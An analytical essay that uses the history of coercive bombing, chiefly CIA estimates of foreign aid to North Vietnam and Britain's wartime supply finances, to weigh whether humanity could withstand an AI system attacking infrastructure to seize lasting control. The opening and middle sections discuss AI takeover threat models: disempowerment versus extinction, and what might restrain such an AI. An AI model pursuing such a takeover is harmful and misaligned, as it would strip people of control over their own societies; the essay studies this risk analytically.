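# Outside help and untouched territory in societies that withstood bombing

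## The argument from bombed societies and the objection to it

Coercive bombing is meant to make a government give in, rather than to conquer its country or kill its population. States have attempted it since the First World War, usually by attacking cities, factories, railways and power stations in the hope that the damage would become unbearable. Writers often treat four countries as proof that bombing does not break a society: Britain, which Germany bombed most heavily in 1940 and 1941; North Vietnam, which the United States bombed from 1965 to 1968 and again in 1972; Serbia, which NATO bombed in 1999; and Ukraine, which Russia has bombed since 2022.

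This history is also relevant to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will (here, by physical force). If countries have survived the destruction of their power stations and ports, perhaps humanity could survive an AI attack on such infrastructure everywhere. The objection is that the bombed countries relied heavily on things in places the attacker did not strike. They also received goods from other states, while humanity as a whole has no other state to turn to.

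No single text appears to give both the argument and the objection in full. Their parts come from the military history of air power and from writing on AI risk, and the step from the first to the second is an inference.

### Terms

A *patron* is a state or group of states outside the attack that supplies a bombed society with goods, money, arms or diplomatic cover. *Sanctuary* is territory that serves the bombed side but that the attacker does not strike. It may be abroad, like the Soviet factories that armed North Vietnam, or inside the country, like a city district the attacker has put off limits. A *supply route* is the sea lane, railway, port or power line that links a patron to the bombed society. A country whose patron is rich and has untouched factories can still run short if the attacker closes the supply route.

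A country *withstands* bombing if its government keeps governing and refuses the attacker's main demand while the bombing lasts. It can do this even with half its power stations in ruins and tens of thousands of its people dead.

### The optimistic argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Heavy bombing has rarely made a society submit.
2. The reasons lie largely in how people and governments respond to attack: they adapt, repair, disperse and go on fighting.
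3. Humanity is larger and more dispersed than any country that anyone has bombed, so those reasons should apply to it at least as strongly.
4. An AI that attacked infrastructure would therefore probably fail to subdue humanity.

The best-known support for the claim about the record comes from the political scientist Robert Pape, whose book *Bombing to Win* (1996) examined 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), in which Pape looks back on that book, distinguishes punishment, which means hurting civilians or the civilian economy, from denial, which means convincing a government that its military plan will fail. He argues that coercion most often succeeds through denial, while punishment is "rarely, if ever, effective". He explains that governments in a serious dispute want to win it and concede when they see that they can't.

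Horowitz and Reiter's later statistical study, *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), gives a higher success rate. It covers all the attempts at air coercion they could identify between 1917 and 1999, and The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their tally of 19 successes and 34 failures in 53 cases. That 36 percent success rate is low, but too high for the word "rarely". The optimist's case gains more from their finding that coercion was more likely to work against targets with greater military vulnerability, whereas greater civilian vulnerability made no difference to the odds. With so few cases, a finding of no effect deserves some caution, but it agrees with Pape's. Success was also less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, and an AI seeking permanent control over humanity would be demanding much more than that.

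Other assessments agree, with varying force. According to RAND's *Air Power as a Coercive Instrument*, coercion through military force "rarely works as planned", which is weaker than saying it fails. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), adds the example of the American and Israeli air war on Iran that began in February 2026. The attackers used AI to help select targets and hit about 500 a day in the opening weeks, but in his judgement they did not make Tehran submit. But an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, criticises Pape's book for spreading a "problematic narrative about strategic attack" and points to newer scholarship on the campaigns he used.

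The closest published work on the step from one country to the whole species is *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), an essay by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND. He and two colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out. They concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They were more worried about engineered pathogens and very potent greenhouse gases, and they judged extinction very hard to cause but possible.

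That finding is about extinction, whereas the optimistic argument is about submission. Humanity could survive as a few million scattered people who might be unable to govern anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why adaptation and survival would fail across a dispersed population. It treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome that could arrive with most people still alive. Dispersal is a strong defence against extinction but a much weaker one against losing control, because control depends on communications, transport and organised force, all of which are easier to destroy than eight billion people.

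Another limit of the argument is that the poor record it relies on comes from bombing used more or less by itself. Bombing combined with ground forces has done far better, and Pape credits that combination with the fall of the Taliban government in 2001 and the conquest of Baghdad in 2003. So the optimistic argument applies only to an AI that can wreck infrastructure and do little else. If the AI also had machines or human allies able to seize ground, the relevant precedents would be conquests, many of which succeeded.

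### The objection

Even if the optimist is right about all of this history, it doesn't settle what kept the bombed countries going. A country that loses a power station or a rail yard can repair it, do without it, or get what it needs from elsewhere. In all four of the famous cases, some of what the country needed came from places the attacker either could not reach or chose not to strike. Because these countries had patrons, their histories don't show how they would have fared alone. An attack on all of humanity would leave no outside state to help, so confidence based on these cases does not carry over to humanity as a whole.

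The objection removes one reason for thinking that humanity wouldn't submit, but gives no reason to think that it would. It also depends on the attack reaching everywhere. If an AI struck some continents and missed others, the regions it missed could supply the rest, and the examples of bombed societies would regain much of their relevance.

The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Country | Main bombing | Attacker | Patrons | Territory the attacker spared | Outcome |
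|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1940–41; flying bombs and rockets in 1944–45 | Germany | United States, Canada and other parts of the Commonwealth and empire | North America, beyond the reach of German bombers | Never defeated; among the victors in 1945 |
| North Vietnam | 1965–68 and 1972 | United States | Soviet Union and China | Soviet and Chinese territory; for long periods, most targets in and around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border | Signed a peace agreement in 1973; won the war in 1975 |
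| Serbia | March to June 1999 | NATO | Russia, mainly through diplomacy | Little abroad; at home, whatever NATO kept off its target list | Gave up control of Kosovo after 78 days |
| Ukraine | Since February 2022 | Russia | European states, the United States and other partners | Neighbouring members of the European Union | War still going on in late November 2026 |

The last column shows that the word "withstood" can cover very different outcomes. Britain is the only one of the four that fits the popular picture of a country that took the bombing, never gave in and finished on the winning side. Even Britain won in 1945 as part of an alliance.

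North Vietnam's result depends on which year is taken as the end point. It refused American demands throughout Operation Rolling Thunder, the campaign of March 1965 to November 1968. It signed an agreement after the raids of 1972, which Pape counts as "at least a modest coercive success" because they brought Hanoi to the table and halted its operations in the South for several years. In 1975 it won the war. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, points out that the American aim had also shrunk by 1972. The smaller aim was easier for Hanoi to concede, since President Johnson had wanted a lasting non-communist South Vietnam, while President Nixon wanted American prisoners back and a decent interval before any collapse.

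Serbia refused NATO's main demand through 78 days of bombing and then accepted it, so by the definition above it withstood the bombing only until that point. Its government and society survived, but Serbia is not a case of successful defiance, because it conceded in the end.

Ukraine has withstood the bombing so far, but the war has no final result to cite. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* (2026) described Russia as still striking the country's energy infrastructure, with about a fifth of Ukraine under Russian control and no deal imminent. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 Ukraine and its backers were still preparing for peace talks.

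### Three explanations of endurance, and a test

Three main factors might explain why these countries held out for as long as they did. The first is outside help, meaning patrons, sanctuary and the supply routes between them. The second is the character of the society: how much industry it has to lose, how well it can repair the damage, how united its people are and what kind of war it is fighting. The third is a limit on the attacker, who may lack the means to do worse or may hold back for political reasons.

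North Vietnam is hard to argue from because it offers evidence for all of these explanations for withstanding bombing at once. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* records that the country got most of its military equipment from the Soviet Union and China, and that it had a farming economy with one steel mill, one cement factory and fewer than ten electric power plants. During Rolling Thunder, the communist forces in the South fought so seldom that they needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the South, which seven trucks could carry. The paper also describes how the United States limited its own bombing. Johnson forbade strikes within thirty miles of the centre of Hanoi, ten miles of the centre of Haiphong and thirty miles of the Chinese border unless he personally approved them, and he halted the whole campaign eight times.

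Many American air commanders blamed these restrictions for the failure. The chapter gives more weight to the kind of war the communists were fighting, and argues that unrestricted bombing probably would not have achieved Johnson's aim while they kept to infrequent guerrilla combat. Pape agrees, and attributes the different result in 1972 to Hanoi's switch to a conventional invasion, which air power and the South Vietnamese army together could stop. Hanoi had the same two patrons in both periods, so having a patron evidently does not guarantee that a country will refuse every demand. The objection, however, requires only that a country need a patron in order to hold out.

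The explanations also overlap. Johnson kept his bombers away from the Chinese border because he feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. North Vietnam's patrons protected it both by sending goods and by making the attacker afraid to go further. Counting the bombing restrictions only as "limits on the attacker" would therefore understate the patrons' contribution.

The optimistic argument largely holds if societies withstood bombing mainly because of their own character, since people would bring the same capacity for repair and improvisation to an AI attack. But if outside help was the main reason, the record offers little reassurance about humanity as a whole.

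The limits on human attackers are harder to apply to an AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that states restrain their wars by observing lines that both sides recognise, such as borders, cities and the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no cities, territory or civilians of its own, so it and its human opponents might share no interest in respecting those lines. Its dependence on people and infrastructure might restrain it instead. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone at once in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, and Vermeer's essay in Scientific American lists the ability to keep running without human support among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction. By the same reasoning, an AI would have cause to spare the power stations and data centres it ran on, though people might not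 be able to use them.

Historical cases can be used to test these explanations. If outside help is necessary, then under bombing of similar severity, states without it should give in or break down sooner than states that have it. If the character of the society matters most, unaided states with plenty of repair capacity and little to lose should last about as long as aided ones. If the attacker's restraint matters most, states should last longer under lighter bombing, with or without a patron. Horowitz and Reiter tested three hypotheses, but none concerned foreign backing, so their results leave the question open.

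One clear case of a state that withstood long and heavy bombing with no patron and no sanctuary would refute the claim that outside help is necessary. Unaided states that collapsed would be weaker evidence for the claim, because a state without allies is often also poor, under blockade or facing an invading army, any of which might have caused the collapse. An attacker may also bomb an isolated state harder because there is no powerful patron to provoke.

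Serbia had the thinnest outside support of the four and conceded within eleven weeks, as the objection would predict. But Pape attributes the concession mostly to the threat of a ground invasion, for which NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Viktor Chernomyrdin, a former prime minister of Serbia's patron, Russia, publicly warned of that invasion. Because Serbia had a weak patron and faced a threatened invasion at the same time, its case alone cannot show how much each contributed to the concession.

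## How foreign aid outweighed bomb damage in North Vietnam

North Vietnam is a useful case for judging how much outside help mattered because American analysts put figures on both the damage and the help. The simplest form of help is to replace what the bombs destroy with goods made abroad. If raids burn fifty trucks in a month and ships deliver sixty, the country ends the month with ten more trucks than it started with, even if it can't build any.

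The analysts worked for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and wrote secret reports for the government that was doing the bombing. They relied largely on aerial photographs, shipping reports and pilots' claims, so all their figures are estimates, some rough.

### Damage and aid in dollars

The CIA's *An Assessment of the Rolling Thunder Program Through 31 May 1967* (1967) estimated the total damage since early 1965 at nearly $266 million and judged that incoming aid "far surpasses" it. The table shows the estimates behind that judgement, in millions of dollars. The last column is total aid divided by total damage.

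| Period | Bomb damage | Economic aid | Soviet military aid | Chinese military aid | Aid per dollar of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 68.7 | 150 | 200 | 45 | 5.7 |
| 1966 | 112.4 | 275 | 360 | 85 | 6.4 |
| January–May 1967 | 84.4 | no estimate | 183 | 50 | at least 2.8 |
| Whole period | 265.5 | at least 425 | 743 | 180 | at least 5.1 |

The analysts gave no figure for economic aid in 1967, so the true ratios in the last two rows must be higher. In 1965 and 1966, aid came to $1,115 million and damage to $181 million, a ratio of about six to one. An earlier paper, the CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam* (1966), had put the ratio at about five to one.

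Bomb damage rose from about $7 million a month in 1965 to almost $17 million a month in early 1967, when American aircraft began attacking the country's main industrial plants. Military aid alone was still nearly three times as large. On a stricter comparison of economic aid with economic damage only, aid was a little over three times as large as damage in 1965 and 1966.

North Vietnam's donors also spent less than the United States. The CIA estimated the direct cost of the air operations over North Vietnam in 1966 at $1,247.5 million, or about $11 for each dollar of damage. The Soviet Union, China and the smaller communist donors together gave $720 million that year. The analysts also took the aid agreements to mean that these countries would pay for North Vietnam's reconstruction, as they had for North Korea's. If the government expected this, it had less reason to give in to save its power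 stations.

### What the dollar figures hide

The CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* (1966) explained that the damage figures measure the cost of restoring what the bombs hit, and warned against treating them as a measure of the bombing's total effect. The figures include some indirect losses, such as poor harvests and lost exports, but leave out the output factories lost through power cuts and the cost of moving industry into the countryside. The analysts thought such uncounted losses came to tens of millions of dollars, which would narrow the gap between aid and damage but not close it.

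The count also leaves out the people killed and wounded, whom foreign aid could not replace. The CIA estimated that by the end of May 1967 the bombing had killed or wounded about 59,200 people, 38,900 of them civilians. It usually assumed that 40 percent of casualties died, which would mean nearly 24,000 deaths. The analysts admitted that the margin of error could be large.

In other ways the damage figures are too high, because North Vietnam didn't need to restore everything it lost. Barracks account for $23 million of the damage, but most of the barracks the Americans attacked were empty by the end of 1965. Restoring the damaged bridges to their original condition would have cost $20.9 million, but North Vietnam had spent only about $4.5 million on temporary repairs that kept traffic moving.

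The aid figures also require careful interpretation, because much of the aid did not replace what the bombing had destroyed. Surface-to-air missiles, anti-aircraft guns and radar made up a little over half of Soviet military aid by value in 1965 and 1966, and ammunition another third. North Vietnam had about 1,200 anti-aircraft guns in February 1965 and about 6,000 two years later. This equipment protected what was still standing and increased the attackers' losses. By the end of May 1967, the United States and South Vietnam had lost 580 aircraft in combat over the North. But missiles and shells can be used only once, so a six-to-one ratio of aid to damage does not mean that North Vietnam was growing richer during the bombing.

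Even when aid exceeded bomb damage in dollar terms, North Vietnam could still be severely short of something specific, such as electricity. By mid-June 1967 the bombing had put about 80 percent of the country's generating capacity out of action. The CIA estimated that repairs would cost only $23.4 million, a small fraction of one year's aid, but money and willing donors could not speed them up by much. Most of the damaged plants would have needed at least four months to restart even partially, and a year or more for full repair. Donors sent diesel generators, which kept a minimum supply going for the most important users, but some towns had perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the power they normally needed.

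Counts of physical goods are therefore more informative than dollars. Trucks are the clearest example of aid outweighing losses. According to the CIA's *Evaluation of Alternative Programs for Bombing North Vietnam* (1967), North Vietnam imported at least 4,400 trucks in the 16 months before June 1967 and lost about 3,400 to air attack, so its fleet grew by about 1,000, to between 12,000 and 13,000. By November, the CIA (1967) counted more than 30 models from at least seven countries, a variety that probably made spare parts hard to find.

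North Vietnam did not fully replace its losses of some other equipment. It had lost at least 76 fighter aircraft by the end of May 1967. Imports and reserves kept in China replaced most of them, but the fleet still shrank from about 110 in 1966 to nearly 90. Imports of railway wagons also fell short of reported losses, although the CIA saw no sign of a shortage and noted that China had enough wagons to fill any gap.

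### Why losing the factories mattered little

When a country makes its own weapons, bombing an arms factory also deprives its army of whatever the factory would have produced. North Vietnam's army got most of its equipment from its patrons and depended very little on domestic production. In 1966 the CIA found no evidence that the country's manufacturers had switched to making military hardware, and its explosives industry supplied only a fraction of what the armed forces used.

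In early 1967 American aircraft attacked North Vietnam's two largest industrial plants, the Thai Nguyen iron and steel complex and the Haiphong cement works. They accounted for $13 million of the $15.9 million in damage to manufacturing up to the end of May. Thai Nguyen smelted pig iron, which it exported mainly to Japan, and made barges, pontoons and fuel tanks from imported steel. The barges and pontoons helped the war effort by carrying supplies or replacing broken bridges, but since their steel already came from abroad, North Vietnam's patrons could send finished equipment instead.

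North Vietnam needed much less cement for the war than its Haiphong works could produce before the bombing. The works had a capacity of 700,000 tons a year. After the raids stopped production, the CIA's *Consequences of Mining the Seaports and Water Approaches to North Vietnam* (1967) estimated that importing 90,000 tons a year, about an eighth of that capacity, would cover military construction and repair.

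The CIA thought that the bombing had ended North Vietnam's hopes of rapid economic growth, and estimated that the country had lost $21.9 million in export earnings. But because its patrons were paying for imports, Hanoi did not have to earn foreign currency to buy trucks or fuel. The analysts concluded that destroying the remaining major industrial plants would not weaken the military effort much.

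An unaided country would struggle to repeat this part of North Vietnam's experience. North Vietnam could treat its factories as expendable because factories abroad were supplying its army. A state that had to make its own weapons would lose its source of them if bombing destroyed its industry.

### Haiphong and the routes from China

Most of this aid came through the port of Haiphong, which handled about three-quarters of the country's dry cargo imports in the first four months of 1967. Railways from China carried the rest. Foreign ships brought most of the seaborne goods. The CIA's *Foreign Shipping to North Vietnam in December 1966* counted 34 foreign communist ships that month, the most in any month in recent years. According to the CIA's *Foreign Shipping to North Vietnam in June 1967*, nine of the eleven non-communist ships that called that month flew the flag of Britain, an American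 ally. Hong Kong companies had chartered these nine ships to China.

In May 1967 the CIA estimated how much each route could carry and how much of that capacity might survive an all-out attack. The table gives these figures in tons a day. The final column shows the capacity the agency estimated would remain under the most effective programme it could envisage, in which mines would close the ports and rivers and aircraft would attack the railways and roads.

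| Route | Yearly average | Rainy season | Yearly average after an all-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiphong | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Hon Gai and Cam Pha ports | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Dong Dang–Hanoi railway | 3,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Lao Cai–Hanoi railway | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Roads from China | 3,200 | 950 | 2,400 |
| Red River | 1,500 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Total, rounded | 13,900 | 12,900 | 3,900 |

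The railway and road figures in the last column are based on earlier experience. Destroying the bridge at Viet Tri had cut the Lao Cai line to about a quarter of its former capacity, and the analysts assumed that attacks on the large Doumer Bridge in Hanoi might do the same to the Dong Dang line. A study of past raids had found that bombing reduced road capacity by at most 25 percent.

North Vietnam was importing about 5,300 tons a day, well under half of what its routes could carry. An all-out attack that destroyed some 70 percent of its transport capacity would therefore cut its imports by only about a quarter. The CIA also thought that the country could manage with about 3,000 tons a day, or 1.1 million tons a year. The yearly figure included 200,000 tons for military goods, 150,000 for petroleum, 90,000 for cement, 330,000 for food or fertiliser, and 330,000 for items such as transport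 and communications equipment.

By this estimate, the remaining routes could carry all essential imports with 900 tons a day to spare. Modern industry would have to stop and most of the economy would fall back to subsistence, but the war could continue at its existing level. Using the roads to capacity would take about 5,000 trucks, which the analysts expected North Vietnam's allies to provide quickly.

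The 3,900 tons a day is an average over the year, and in the four rainy months the roads could carry less than a third of their average load. The same calculation for those months gives about 2,200 tons a day, well below the essential 3,000. The dry-season figure of about 4,700 tons would have left a surplus to store for the rains, if North Vietnam could protect its stocks. The CIA cautioned that its list of essential imports depended on many assumptions and could change considerably.

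The agency repeated the estimate in its June memorandum for the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara passed on the agency's belief that none of the bombing programmes under discussion would reduce the flow of goods enough to affect the war in the South. Some in Washington still saw a point in more bombing, and one of those programmes was a proposal by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to expand it.

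### Chinese troops and the labour they freed

China also sent people. The CIA estimated that up to 48,000 Chinese support troops were in North Vietnam in mid-1967, building, repairing and defending transport facilities. Up to 34,000 of them were engineers working on the two railway lines to China. The Soviet Union had far fewer personnel there, with 2,500 to 3,000 military technicians in 1965 and 1,000 to 1,500 by mid-1967. All these figures are wartime CIA estimates, and the Chinese one may well be too low.

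The Chinese force included anti-aircraft troops, though the CIA did not say how many. The agency expected China to reinforce its anti-aircraft and logistical units along the Hanoi–Dong Dang line if the United States intensified its attacks there.

North Vietnam had about 72,000 of its own people repairing transport routes full time. Without the Chinese engineers, it would have needed almost 50 percent more people to do the same work. It could probably have found enough people, because full-time transport and repair work took only about 4 percent of the country's 4.3 million men aged 15 to 49, and women made up about 40 percent of the repair crews. Finding people with the right skills would have been harder. The CIA reported that bridge and railway repair required training, and that people with modern skills, such as operators of heavy equipment, were scarce. The Chinese troops took over much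 of this work in the north, which presumably left more trained Vietnamese for the heavily bombed roads further south.

### Farming and countermeasures as rival explanations

The CIA attributed North Vietnam's endurance to foreign aid, a farming economy with few important targets, and a system of countermeasures that occupied between 575,000 and 700,000 people, about half of them part time. If the last two would have been enough by themselves, the aid was useful but not necessary.

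The farming economy explains much of why North Vietnam withstood the bombing, at least at first. The CIA thought that losing imports would have little effect on farming and local crafts if food did not run short. *SNIE 10 1 66*, a US intelligence estimate, stated that the guerrilla war in the South also needed few supplies from the North, because the communist forces there got almost all their food and fuel within South Vietnam.

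North Vietnam also came to rely partly on its patrons for food. The 1966 rice harvest fell about 300,000 tons short of the usual 4.5 million. The CIA blamed both the bombing and bad weather but could not separate their effects. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Alternative Means of Maintaining Import Traffic* put food imports by sea at about 80,000 tons in 1966, 460,000 in 1967, and more than 890,000 in the twelve months to June 1969. By then imported food supplied a fifth of the calories that North Vietnamese people ate, and the average diet was already close to the minimum.

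That growth also undermines the 1967 estimate of essential imports, which allowed 330,000 tons a year for food or fertiliser. With the later food figure, essential imports rise to about 4,500 tons a day, more than the 3,900 that the analysts thought an all-out attack would leave. North Vietnam, a farming country, could evidently withstand two years of bombing without much foreign food, but it did not remain self-sufficient.

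Many of the countermeasures, however, were home-made. Repair crews built extra crossings beside bridges, often before the bombers came, using timber, stone and much manual labour. Photographs of 46 important bridges that the Americans had bombed showed 99 of these bypasses, which included ferries, fords, pontoons and cable bridges. The CIA calculated that cutting one bridge took about six sorties and cutting a bridge and two bypasses took 18, so each bypass added about as much to the attacker's work as the original bridge had.

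North Vietnam moved 18.7 million tons of goods in 1964 and 20.2 million in 1966. Railway freight fell, but roads, rivers and coastal boats carried more. The average journey got shorter, however, so total transport work (tons multiplied by distance) dropped by about 9 percent. The CIA's *Rolling Thunder* (September 1967) reported that the transport system had more capacity and flexibility after 30 months of bombing than at the start.

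By mid-1967 the government had also evacuated probably about half the residents of Hanoi and half those of Haiphong. A North Vietnamese defence official claimed that 95 percent of air-raid casualties were people outside shelters. Evacuating people and digging shelter trenches needed little help from abroad.

Other countermeasures could not have worked without imports. Raids destroyed about 86 percent of the main fuel storage, so North Vietnam spread its fuel among more than 100 small tank sites and a large stock of 55-gallon drums. This protected the fuel from bombs, but the fuel itself came from abroad, and seaborne imports of it rose from 170,000 tons in 1965 to 200,000 in 1966. The generators that replaced the power stations and the trucks on the repaired roads were also imported. The CIA predicted no crippling labour shortage provided that morale stayed high, losses in the South did not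 rise sharply and imports of necessary equipment continued.

North Vietnam could probably have governed its villages, patched its roads and fed most of its people for some time without foreign aid. But it clearly needed aid to fight on the scale it did, because it could not otherwise have built the air defences it had by 1967, kept thousands of trucks running or supplied an expanding war in the South. The evidence is weaker that Hanoi needed aid to refuse to give in, since a government can refuse a demand even when it has little left to fight with.

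### The mining of the ports in 1972

In 1972 the United States mined North Vietnam's ports, including Haiphong. The CIA's *The Overall Impact of the US Bombing and Mining Program* (1972) estimated that overland imports in June and July came to about 3,000 tons a day, less than half an earlier daily rate. The agency called this a "most tenuous estimate" based on very limited information.

If the figure is roughly right, cutting the main supply route reduced imports sharply but did not stop them. The figure also matches the level that the agency had called essential in 1967. This is weak evidence that North Vietnam had enough, because the country had become more dependent on imported food since 1967 and was now waging a conventional invasion, which uses far more fuel and ammunition than guerrilla war.

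The loss of the ports also made the Soviet Union dependent on China, its rival, to get deliveries through. The CIA had predicted this in 1967, reasoning that the remaining routes would be under Beijing's control.

Hanoi signed the peace agreement the following January, but the mining was not the only reason, since the invasion had stalled and the United States had reduced its demands. North Vietnam could still receive aid after losing its ports because its land border with China gave it a second supply route.

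## How Britain paid for and received supplies under attack

Unlike North Vietnam, Britain had no land route to a patron after France fell in June 1940, so almost everything it got from abroad had to come by sea. At first it also had to pay for most of these goods, whereas the Soviet Union and China largely financed North Vietnam's imports. To replace its losses from abroad, Britain therefore needed a way to pay and an open sea route. In the winter of 1940–41 it nearly ran out of dollars while German submarines, ships and aircraft were attacking that route.

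### Paying in gold and dollars

American manufacturers wanted to be paid in dollars, which the British government could get by exporting goods, selling gold, or selling American shares that it requisitioned from British owners. It could not borrow from American banks because the Johnson Act barred loans to countries in arrears on their First World War debts and the Neutrality Act barred loans to countries at war. *North American Supply* (Hall, 1955), a British official history, puts the government's reserve at the outbreak of war at $2,800 million to $2,900 million in gold and saleable dollar securities. Officials thought this was very little for a long war.

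The war also made it harder for Britain to earn money from exports. Factories that made weapons had less capacity for export goods, and German conquests closed many markets. In the last quarter of 1940, the volume of British exports was 44 percent of its 1935 level.

Around the time of the Dunkirk evacuation in 1940, the British government decided to buy as many arms as it could and deal with payment later. In June it took over France's arms contracts in the United States for about $800 million and bought $43 million of surplus American weapons. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, had already told President Roosevelt that Britain would pay for as long as it could, and that he hoped supplies would continue when it could no longer pay.

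Britain's holdings of gold and dollars, excluding securities, fell from $2,100 million at the end of 1939 to $897 million at the end of September 1940. By 28 December they were down to $385 million, of which about $295 million was available to spend. The Treasury had wanted to keep at least $600 million, because the reserve also covered the dollar purchases of other countries that traded in sterling.

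On 15 October 1940 the British ambassador warned the American Treasury that "the red light had gone up about finance". Hall dates a five-month standstill in major new orders from that warning. American firms went on delivering under old contracts but would not risk large new ones without proof that Britain could pay. On 19 December ministers in London met to discuss how to pay bills due from the 24th. Britain managed with stopgaps. An American warship collected $150 million of gold from South Africa in January 1941, and the Belgian government lent gold worth $300 million in March.

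By the end of 1940 Britain had paid $1,380 million on government orders in the United States, much of it for future production. Only $660 million was for goods already delivered. Another $570 million went on advance payments, and $150 million went on equipping factories that Britain would later depend on. In *Studies of Overseas Supply*, Hall and Wrigley (1956) call British orders and investment the largest single reason American munitions output more than doubled before the United States entered the war in December 1941.

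### Lend-Lease and Canadian aid

Lend-Lease, the American solution to the payment problem, grew partly out of a proposal about ships. In November 1940 Roosevelt suggested to Arthur Purvis, Britain's chief purchasing agent, that the United States might build 300 merchant ships and rent them to Britain, and that the same arrangement might cover other supplies. He announced the principle on 17 December, and the Lend-Lease Act became law on 11 March 1941. The Act let the American government order weapons and other goods itself and transfer them, without requiring cash, to countries whose defence it judged important to its own. Congress voted the first $7,000 million on 27 March.

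This aid came with conditions. The American administration pressed Britain to sell British-owned companies in the United States. The largest one sold was the American Viscose Corporation, which belonged to the British textile firm Courtaulds. Congress also obtained a promise that none of the $7,000 million would pay for contracts Britain had already signed. Britain had to keep paying for these itself, helped by an American government loan secured on most of its remaining assets in the United States.

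The table shows where the British Commonwealth's munitions came from, as percentages of total value. The economist R. G. D. Allen compiled the figures for a 1946 paper, and Hall reproduces them. They include supplies to forces fighting far from Britain. "North America" is the sum of the three columns before it.

| Period | United Kingdom | Canada | Bought in the United States | Lend-lease | North America | Other Commonwealth |
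|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939–December 1940 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| 1942 | 72.6 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 1.9 |
| 1943 | 62.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 24.5 | 35.7 | 1.9 |
| 1944 | 61.2 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 1.2 |
| January–June 1945 | 66.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 21.0 | 32.2 | 1.7 |
| Whole war | 69.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 | 1.6 |

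In 1941 the Commonwealth still got nearly four times as many munitions from cash purchases in the United States as from lend-lease. Lend-lease did not overtake cash purchases until 1942, and its share was highest in 1944.

Excluding petroleum, food made up 29 percent of lend-lease aid to the Commonwealth in 1941, or about $290 million, compared with roughly an eighth over the whole war. American officials put lend-lease food at about 10 percent of Britain's total food supply. North America's share was larger than that, because Canada was also a large supplier.

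Britain at first paid Canada partly in gold, and Commonwealth countries had sent it $225 million worth by the end of 1940. Canada later gave Britain a billion Canadian dollars, and from 1943 it gave further supplies under a scheme called mutual aid. In the financial year 1943–44, Canada spent 723 million Canadian dollars on mutual aid to Britain, including 169 million on food and farm products. Britain still bought another 1,133 million dollars' worth of Canadian goods and services that year, including 252 million of food. It could afford this largely because Canada paid 530 million for the upkeep of Canadian forces overseas, which gave Britain Canadian dollars to spend.

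By August 1945 the United Kingdom had also given the United States goods and services worth about £1,200 million, compared with the £5,050 million it had received in lend-lease.

### The timing of aid and the Blitz

The main Blitz, the German night bombing of British cities, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941. The table compares these dates with those of the payment crisis and the start of lend-lease.

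| Date | German attack | Payment and supply |
|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | The fall of France gives Germany Atlantic bases | Britain takes over the French contracts |
| September 1940 | The main Blitz begins | Gold and dollar holdings fall to $897 million |
| October–November 1940 | Raids continue, including one that devastates Coventry | Most large new American orders stall |
| December 1940 | A fire raid burns much of the City of London | Holdings fall to $385 million; Roosevelt announces the lend-lease principle |
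| March 1941 | The Blitz continues | The Lend-Lease Act becomes law and Congress votes the first money |
| May 1941 | The main Blitz ends | The Act is two months old |
| December 1941 | The submarine campaign continues | Lend-lease aid to the Commonwealth reaches about $1,080 million |

The Commonwealth received $1,080 million of lend-lease aid in 1941, less than 4 percent of its total for the war. Only $86 million of that was munitions sent to the United Kingdom. About two-thirds of the wartime total came in 1943 and 1944. Lend-lease deliveries therefore explain very little of how Britain withstood the Blitz.

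Hall writes that the flow of munitions from the United States and Canada was hardly more than a "trickle" until late 1941. This is hard to reconcile with a North American share of nearly 17 percent for 1941, unless most of the goods arrived towards the end of the year. But even if they arrived steadily, most would have come after the bombers had mostly left.

During the Blitz, Britain bought food, oil and raw materials from the empire and the Americas. Ships delivered 8.4 million tons of imports, not counting oil, in the last quarter of 1940. Britain also received aircraft and weapons under its own contracts and those it had taken over from France, and it acquired fifty old American destroyers to escort convoys. Aircrew were training in Canada, where there were no raids.

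The munitions Britain bought may have mattered more than their share of the total suggests, because weapons matter more when an army is short of them. Hall and Wrigley argue, of supplies from the eastern Commonwealth, that a few early guns could be more valuable than thousands a year or two later. The same reasoning applies to the American rifles and field guns that reached Britain in the summer of 1940, after its army had left most of its equipment in France.

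The British government also expected more help. Otherwise, spending the reserve so quickly would have made little sense, because Britain would have had to make its dollars last for years. The American government's *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* similarly describes the Act as assuring Britain of a "continuous and mounting flow of arms and food". In the spring of 1941, most of the promised goods had yet to arrive.

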